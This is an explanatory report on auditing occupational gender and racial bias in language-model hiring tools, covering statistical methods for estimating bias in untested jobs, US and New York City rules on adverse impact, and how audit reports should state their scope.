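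A job's tasks may predict the bias better than its pay does. Llama 3.1's probability of choosing a woman was 7.6 points higher when an advertisement mentioned career counselling and 5.6 points higher when it mentioned writing. Mentions of technical and financial skills lowered the probability, which fits the stereotype. Mentions of cooking and hospitality also lowered it, so an auditor relying on stereotypes about housework would have guessed the wrong direction for cooking.

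The wording of a job advertisement also affects bias, separately from the tasks it describes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of advertisements, for example between words that suggest assertiveness and words that suggest cooperation, and found that the style itself triggered bias in the models' hiring decisions. A prediction could take this into account only if it were based on the advertisement rather than the occupation code.

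### Pulling noisy estimates towards similar occupations

A multilevel model combines what an audit measured for one occupation with what it found for similar ones. It treats each occupation's true gap as the average for its group plus a deviation of its own. If the measurement is noisy, the model relies more on the group average. Higgins and colleagues give the weight on the average as

noise² / (noise² + spread²)

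where the noise is the standard error of the measured gap and the spread is the one within the group.

In this invented example, the average gap is +8 points in construction and −4 in healthcare support, and the spread within each group is 5 points. With 50 pairs of applications, the noise is also about 5 points, so the weight on the group average is 25/(25 + 25), or one half. With 200 pairs, the noise is 2.5 points and the weight is one fifth.

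| Occupation | Pairs tested | Measured gap | Group average | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 50 | +18 | +8 | +13 | +6 to +20 |
| Electricians | 200 | +18 | +8 | +16 | +12 to +20 |
| Dental assistants | 50 | +2 | −4 | −1 | −8 to +6 |
| Roofers | 0 | none | +8 | +8 | −2 to +18 |

Carpenters and electricians have the same measured gap, but the estimate for carpenters moves further from it because it is based on fewer prompts. For dental assistants, the estimated gap is in the opposite direction from the measured one. Roofers have no measurement, so their estimate is the construction average, with a range based on the spread within the group.

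The range for roofers is half as wide as the ±20 points we would get without grouping. It is narrower only because we assume that occupations in the same group are fairly similar. If the spread within construction were 9 points instead of 5, the range would be about ±18.

The ranges also treat the group averages and spreads as known, although the auditor has to estimate them. In *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (2021), van Aert, Schmid and colleagues simulated intervals of this kind for studies that already had a measurement. The intervals were much too narrow when the true spread was small but not negligible. A fully Bayesian version of the model, which also assigns probabilities to the averages and spreads, accounts for more of this uncertainty.

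Bias is harder to estimate when no occupation in the group has been tested. If the audit had tested nothing in construction, the model would use the average of the other groups instead, and the range for roofers would again be at least ±20 points.

### Leaving out one occupation or a whole group

An auditor can check a prediction method on occupations whose gaps are already known. In the simplest check, the auditor leaves out one occupation, fits the prediction model to the rest, predicts the gap for the omitted occupation and compares it with the measured gap. The auditor repeats this for every occupation and averages the errors.

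A stricter check leaves out a whole major group at a time. The table shows both checks on nine invented occupations whose gaps the auditor has measured precisely. Each prediction is the average gap of the other occupations in the same group or, if the whole group is left out, the average of the other two groups.

| Group | Measured gaps | Predictions, one occupation left out | Prediction, whole group left out |
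|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | +12, +8, +4 | +6, +8, +10 | −4 |
| Office | +2, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +1 | 0 |
| Care | −4, −8, −12 | −10, −8, −6 | +4 |

When one occupation is left out and its bias is inferred from the rest, the average error is 3.3 points. When a whole group is left out, the average error is 8.4 points, which is worse than the 5.8 points from guessing zero bias for every occupation.

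Predictions look good in the first check because two construction jobs are always available to predict the third. That is a fair test if an audit's list omits only scattered occupations, such as roofers when carpenters and electricians are included. But many audits omit whole areas of work, as Gadhia and colleagues' list did with transportation. Only the second check covers this situation, where an auditor has to predict the gap for truck drivers without results for any transportation job.

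To check how well bias in untested occupations can be inferred, an auditor should hold out tested occupations that resemble the untested ones. If an audit covers only jobs that require a degree, a useful check is to hold out those with the lowest educational requirements and predict their bias from the others. This may still be too easy a test, because the untested jobs require even less education.

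A technical flaw in both checks partly explains the poor result in the last column. Leaving out the construction jobs, which have large gaps, lowers the average gap of the remaining jobs. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that leaving out single cases produces a perfect negative correlation between the case left out and the average of the rest. A method that always predicts this average would therefore appear to do worse than chance if the auditor scored it by correlation. The effect is large with three groups but small with 23. Reporting the size of the errors and comparing them with those from a simple guess is still safer.

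No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a test that leaves out whole major groups. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi came fairly close. They set aside a random 10% of their advertisements to check how well individual words predicted the model's choices, and the words explained about half of the variation. But the remaining 90% included many advertisements for the same occupations, such as accountant, so this result applies to new advertisements for occupations already in the data.

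*Bias after Prompting* (2025) put sentences about new occupations into the prompt as examples. The researchers took these occupations from Winogender, leaving out job titles that duplicated or meant the same as a WinoBias title. The models' biases still correlated at 0.9 or higher with their underlying biases. This is good evidence that the biases persist when the examples change, but the researchers did not try to predict the gap for each new occupation.

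Auditors could run the stricter test on existing data, because Van der Linden and colleagues have published their generated profiles. They could fit a curve without the healthcare occupations, for example, and see how well it predicts them. With only 41 occupations, some groups would contain just one or two, and their results would be very uncertain.

### Validity generalisation and synthetic validity

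Personnel psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. They measure a hiring test's validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A study in one company might include only 70 workers, and results for the same test differed so much between companies that many psychologists thought every employer needed its own study.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1977 that much of this variation was noise. Their method, validity generalisation, subtracts the variance due to small samples and other flaws from the variance between studies. For example, suppose the average validity is 0.25 and the results have a standard deviation of 0.14. With 68 workers per study, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11, which leaves about 0.08 for real differences between jobs. If those differences follow a bell curve, 90% of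 jobs have a validity above 0.25 − 1.28 × 0.08, or about 0.15. The test would then be useful for nearly all jobs of this kind, including those nobody has studied.

Hunter applied this reasoning to the General Aptitude Test Battery, which US employment offices used to refer people to employers. He used 515 studies to draw conclusions about some 12,000 jobs. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the work in 1989. It accepted that validity could extend to some unstudied jobs, but it estimated the average validity at about 0.3, well below Hunter's figure.

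Critics of the method point out that a few small studies can't reliably detect real differences between jobs, so finding little or no variation is weak evidence that the jobs are alike. Employers usually have performance data only for the applicants they hired, which lowers the measured correlation. Researchers correct for this, but Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the corrections had often been too large. They estimated the correlation for tests of general mental ability at 0.31, compared with the 0.51 that psychologists had cited for decades.

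Synthetic validity, which Charles Lawshe proposed in 1952, is a method for estimating how well a test predicts performance in a new job. Psychologists divide many jobs into components, such as operating machinery or dealing with customers, and estimate how well each test predicts performance on each component. They then combine the estimates for the components of the new job. The method was meant for small employers, who have too few workers for a study of their own.

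An auditor could do the same with gaps. Say heavy lifting adds 6 points in favour of men, night shifts add 2, and patient care subtracts 7. A hospital porter does all three, so the predicted gap is +1. But if the model reacts mainly to the word "porter" and associates it with men, the true gap could be +9. Adding up components works only if the model responds to them separately and in the same way in every job.

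Synthetic validity has the same weakness, and it also relies on people's judgement of which components matter in a job. Schmidt and In-Sue Oh objected in 2010 that its estimates may hardly differ between jobs. Mental ability helps with almost every component, so a test of it gets a similar validity whichever components a job involves.

### How far the comparison with hiring tests goes

Validity generalisation and occupational bias audits both start with noisy results for a limited set of jobs, subtract the variation due to noise, and use the remaining spread to judge untested jobs. This works only if the tested jobs resemble the rest. Employers and researchers rarely choose jobs for validity studies at random, so Hunter's 515 studies, like a hand-picked list of job titles, may not represent the untested jobs.

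The main difference is that validities are nearly always positive, while gaps can be positive or negative. An employer who knows that a test has a validity of at least 0.15 in most jobs can use it without knowing the exact figure for roofers. In the audit of 41 occupations, however, Schmidt and Hunter's calculation gives 2 − 1.28 × 10, or about −11, so even the direction of the bias can't be assumed to hold in most other jobs.

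Psychologists also have a fairly good explanation for why their results carry over: people with higher mental ability learn most jobs faster. There is no comparable explanation for why a model favours men in one occupation and women in another, so it is hard to predict which untested occupations will follow the pattern.

A validity study, which measures how well a test predicts performance, can also remain useful for many years, whereas a model's gaps can change with the next version. The racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured favoured White names in GPT-3.5-turbo and Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and was not significantly different from zero in GPT-5.4-mini. A database of gaps by job component would therefore need new measurements for every model version.

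Psychologists borrow results from other jobs, within the limits that US hiring guidelines set, because a new validity study takes months and needs many workers. Testing a model on one more occupation is far easier. At the speed Bone and colleagues reported, testing 200 pairs of roofing applications would take about five minutes. The result would have a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 20 for a prediction from the average. Prediction is therefore most useful to people who can't run the tool themselves, such as a buyer comparing products before signing a contract.

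## Stating the scope of an audit and meeting hiring rules

A buyer who can't run a screening tool has to rely on what the seller publishes about it. Hiring rules differ in how much sellers and employers must report about individual jobs. US federal guidelines call for assessing each job separately, while New York City's law on hiring software allows a single set of figures for all the jobs a tool handles.

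### Adverse impact in each job

The main US standard is the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted jointly with three other federal agencies. The Guidelines apply to tests, interviews, reviews of applications and anything else an employer uses to select people. A procedure has an adverse impact if it selects members of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than members of another. The employer then normally needs evidence that the procedure is valid.

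Federal agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* gives the calculation:

1. Divide the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied.
2. Find the group with the highest selection rate.
3. Divide each other group's rate by that rate to get its impact ratio.
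4. Check whether any ratio is below four-fifths, or 80%, which usually indicates adverse impact.

In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 48 of 80 White applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The impact ratio is 30/60, or 50%, well below the threshold.

In the bank teller audit, the selection rates are 62% for men and 56% for women, so the ratio is 90% and the tool passes. But the same 6-point gap gives a ratio of 70% if the rates are 20% and 14%. A tool with the same gap in every occupation could therefore pass for tellers and fail for a job that accepts a smaller share of applicants. Auditors should publish the two selection rates along with the gap.

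The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. Say an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. Black applicants are hired at 75% of the rate of White applicants, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant instead of a White one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The EEOC would not assume adverse impact from these numbers alone.

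Samples are often small when an employer assesses each job separately. The Guidelines therefore let agencies consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same way in similar circumstances elsewhere. Three years of data on roofers still cover only that job, whereas adding bank tellers to enlarge the sample would mix two jobs.

An audit that swaps names on identical applications doesn't measure adverse impact, which concerns the men and women who actually applied, whose qualifications may differ. A tool that ignores names could still have an adverse impact on women by rejecting people with career breaks. A tool that favours men's names might escape scrutiny if later interviews offset the effect, because agencies usually don't examine a single step when the whole hiring process for a job shows no adverse impact.

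### Using validity evidence from another job

An employer can support a test with a validity study from elsewhere. For studies that correlate test scores with job performance, the EEOC sets these conditions:

- The study clearly shows that the test is valid.
- Workers in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours, and an analysis of each job shows this.
- The study examines fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market. An employer that can't do its own fairness study may sometimes use the evidence without one.

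The employer can't rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly. Promotional literature and a test's general reputation don't count as evidence.

Under these conditions, a study of roofers at one company could support using the same test for roofers at another, but not for bank tellers. These conditions are far stricter than Hunter's approach to validity generalisation.

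An auditor could adopt the second condition and generalize a measured gap only to jobs with the same main tasks, using O*NET to compare them. This would be a sensible minimum, but a model's output may depend on the job title instead of the tasks.

### Changes to the Guidelines in 2025 and 2026

The US government has turned against disparate-impact liability, which makes employers responsible for unjustified differences in outcomes even if they didn't intend them. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to eliminate its use as far as possible. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

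The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In July, the EEOC announced a plan to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the announcement as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations on July 31, but the EEOC's version remained valid for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

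The law would still focus on individual jobs if the Guidelines were rescinded, because Title VII itself requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question". Only Congress or the courts can change that requirement.

The Justice Department also wants plaintiffs to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity. Name-swap audits are well suited to providing this evidence, but only for the occupations they test.

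### Pooled results in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023), requires auditors to compute impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not require them to break the results down by job.

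An auditor may also combine past data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough past data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, such as invented applications. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

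In this invented example, an insurer uses a tool to hire clerks, a logistics company uses it to hire warehouse workers, and an auditor pools their data:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 200 of 400 (50%) | 330 of 600 (55%) | 91% |
| Warehouse workers | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 63% |
| Both jobs | 400 of 900 (44%) | 380 of 800 (48%) | 94% |

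The pooled ratio is 94%, with women selected at a slightly higher rate. The logistics company can rely on this audit because it contributed data, even though the tool selects women for warehouse work at less than two-thirds of the men's rate and readers can't discover this from the published summary.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 20% of applicants for clerk jobs and 60% of applicants for warehouse jobs, regardless of sex. If 800 women and 200 men apply to be clerks, and 200 women and 800 men apply for warehouse work, the tool selects 28% of women and 52% of men overall. The ratio of those rates is 54%, which is a clear failure.

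A published audit shows how hard pooled figures are to interpret. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared their employer Eightfold's hiring software with several language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs across various industries and roles. They removed names from the résumés and counted a score at or above each model's median as a selection. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, selected 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men, a ratio of 0.997, where 1 means equal rates.

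That ratio is consistent with a large gap between women and men in some jobs. If a tenth of the women and a tenth of the men had applied for warehouse work, and GPT-4o had selected 45% of those women and 65% of those men, selecting 71% of the women and 69% of the men in the other jobs would produce the same overall rates. GPT-4o's lowest ratio by race was 0.774, which fails the four-fifths test, but part of that disparity could arise because the groups applied for different jobs. Results by job would help to settle both questions.

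### Rules in the European Union and other US states

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk and therefore requires conformity assessments and continuing monitoring, as Gao and colleagues note. This applies to recruitment for any occupation, but the Act doesn't list occupations that providers must test. The closest requirement is that test data should be sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is meant for. A provider that markets a tool for warehouse hiring would find it hard to meet that standard with data on accountants.

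The original start date for these duties was August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as passed, required employers to assess the systems they use for employment decisions but did not specify which occupations to test. Legislators have since changed its start date, so employers need to check the version in force.

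California's regulations, in effect since October 2025, give employers a more direct reason to test the jobs they hire for. If someone sues over an automated hiring system, the evidence can include whether the employer tested the system for bias, and the quality, recency and scope of that testing. An audit of five office jobs would presumably do little to help an employer defend against a claim from a rejected roofer.

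### The Workday case

Workday supplies hiring software to many employers. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action discrimination claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated.

Derek Mobley, who brought the case, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday and was rejected for all of them. In May 2025, the court allowed an age claim to go ahead for applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, whatever job they had applied for. The people affected by such a case can come from almost any occupation, so an audit of a few occupations would provide little evidence about most of their applications.

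### What to include in an audit report

The Guidelines provide a partial model for reporting. Under the EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), employers should keep records of adverse impact for each job. If they group jobs in a validity study, they have to describe each one and justify the grouping. The EEOC also considers it desirable to give job titles with codes from a government list that O*NET has since replaced.

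Audits of language models need somewhat more, because readers will want to apply the result to occupations that nobody tested. In an invented example, a company's staff choose 15 occupations and test its hiring tool with 200 pairs of applications for each. A complete description of the scope would look like this:

| What to state | Entry for the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Target population | All occupations for which US customers may use the tool |
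| Classification and version | 2018 SOC, 867 detailed occupations |
| Selection rule | Staff chose 15 occupations that are common among current customers |
| Coverage by count | 15 of 867 occupations, or 1.7% |
| Coverage by employment | 12.4 million of 155.5 million jobs, or 8% |
| Major groups missed | 18 of 23, including construction, production and transportation |
| Average gap | 0.4 points in favour of men |
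| Between-occupation spread | 6 points, estimated from the 15 |
| Confidence interval | −0.9 to +1.7 points, for the average of these 15 only |
| Model version | Exact name and version of the model, with the dates of testing |

The report should also list the 15 occupations, the job titles in the prompts, and the two selection rates for each occupation. A buyer can then calculate how much of its own use the audit covers.

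The confidence interval is the easiest entry to get wrong. Staff chose the 15 occupations by judgement, so the interval in the table doesn't apply to all 867. If the company had drawn the 15 at random and found the same gaps, the average for all occupations could be from about −3 to +4 points, and the prediction interval for one further occupation would run from −13 to +14.

The model version matters because gaps have changed direction between model generations. If the company switches to a new model a month after the audit, the published figures no longer apply to the product, even though New York City's annual audit isn't due for another eleven months.

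### Correcting an overbroad claim

The company's marketing department might summarise this audit as follows:

> Our hiring tool is free of gender bias. In 6,000 test applications, men and women had the same chance of an interview.

The figure of 6,000 is accurate, but it counts applications, and a reader may take it as evidence about a wide range of jobs. "Free of gender bias" also covers the 18 major groups that the audit missed. Nor is the claim true of the tested occupations if their measured gaps ran, say, from 12 points in favour of men for software developers to 10 points in favour of women for registered nurses. A corrected version would be:

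> In March 2026, we tested our hiring tool on 15 occupations chosen by our staff. They make up 1.7% of US occupations and 8% of jobs. The average gap was 0.4 points in favour of men, with a margin of error of 1.3 points that applies only to these occupations. Gaps in individual occupations ranged from 12 points in favour of men (software developers) to 10 points in favour of women (registered nurses). We did not test any jobs in construction, production, transportation or 15 other major groups, so these results do not show how the tool treats applicants for those jobs.

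The company would also need to name the model version, which it could do in a footnote. The gaps for developers and nurses are the most useful part of the statement for a hospital about to hire nurses, though the company may not like publishing them.

### The cost of reporting by occupation

A seller could object that reporting all this is expensive. Staff have to match job titles to codes and check the statistics, and lawyers will want to review every published gap. Results by occupation also give plaintiffs more evidence, and with enough occupations a few large gaps will appear by chance.

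Most of the list, however, requires no new testing. The auditor already knows which occupations and model version the audit used, can look up 15 codes in less than an afternoon, and can calculate the spread from existing results.

The computing cost of testing more occupations is small. Anzenberg and colleagues paid about $10.50 per 1,000 decisions with GPT-4o. At that price, testing one more occupation with 200 pairs of applications would cost about $4, and testing all 867 occupations would cost about $3,600. People's time is the larger expense, especially if experts have to write realistic applications for each job.

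Legal risk is a more serious objection, because a company that publishes a 12-point gap for software developers may well attract a lawsuit that a pooled average would have avoided. But the gap affects applicants whether or not the company publishes it, and plaintiffs may be able to obtain the results in court. A breakdown by occupation can also protect a seller, as in the example where a tool with no gap in either job had a pooled ratio of 54%.

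An auditor can manage false alarms by retesting large gaps with new prompts and publishing both results. A seller that finds all this too expensive can advertise the result only for the 15 occupations it tested.
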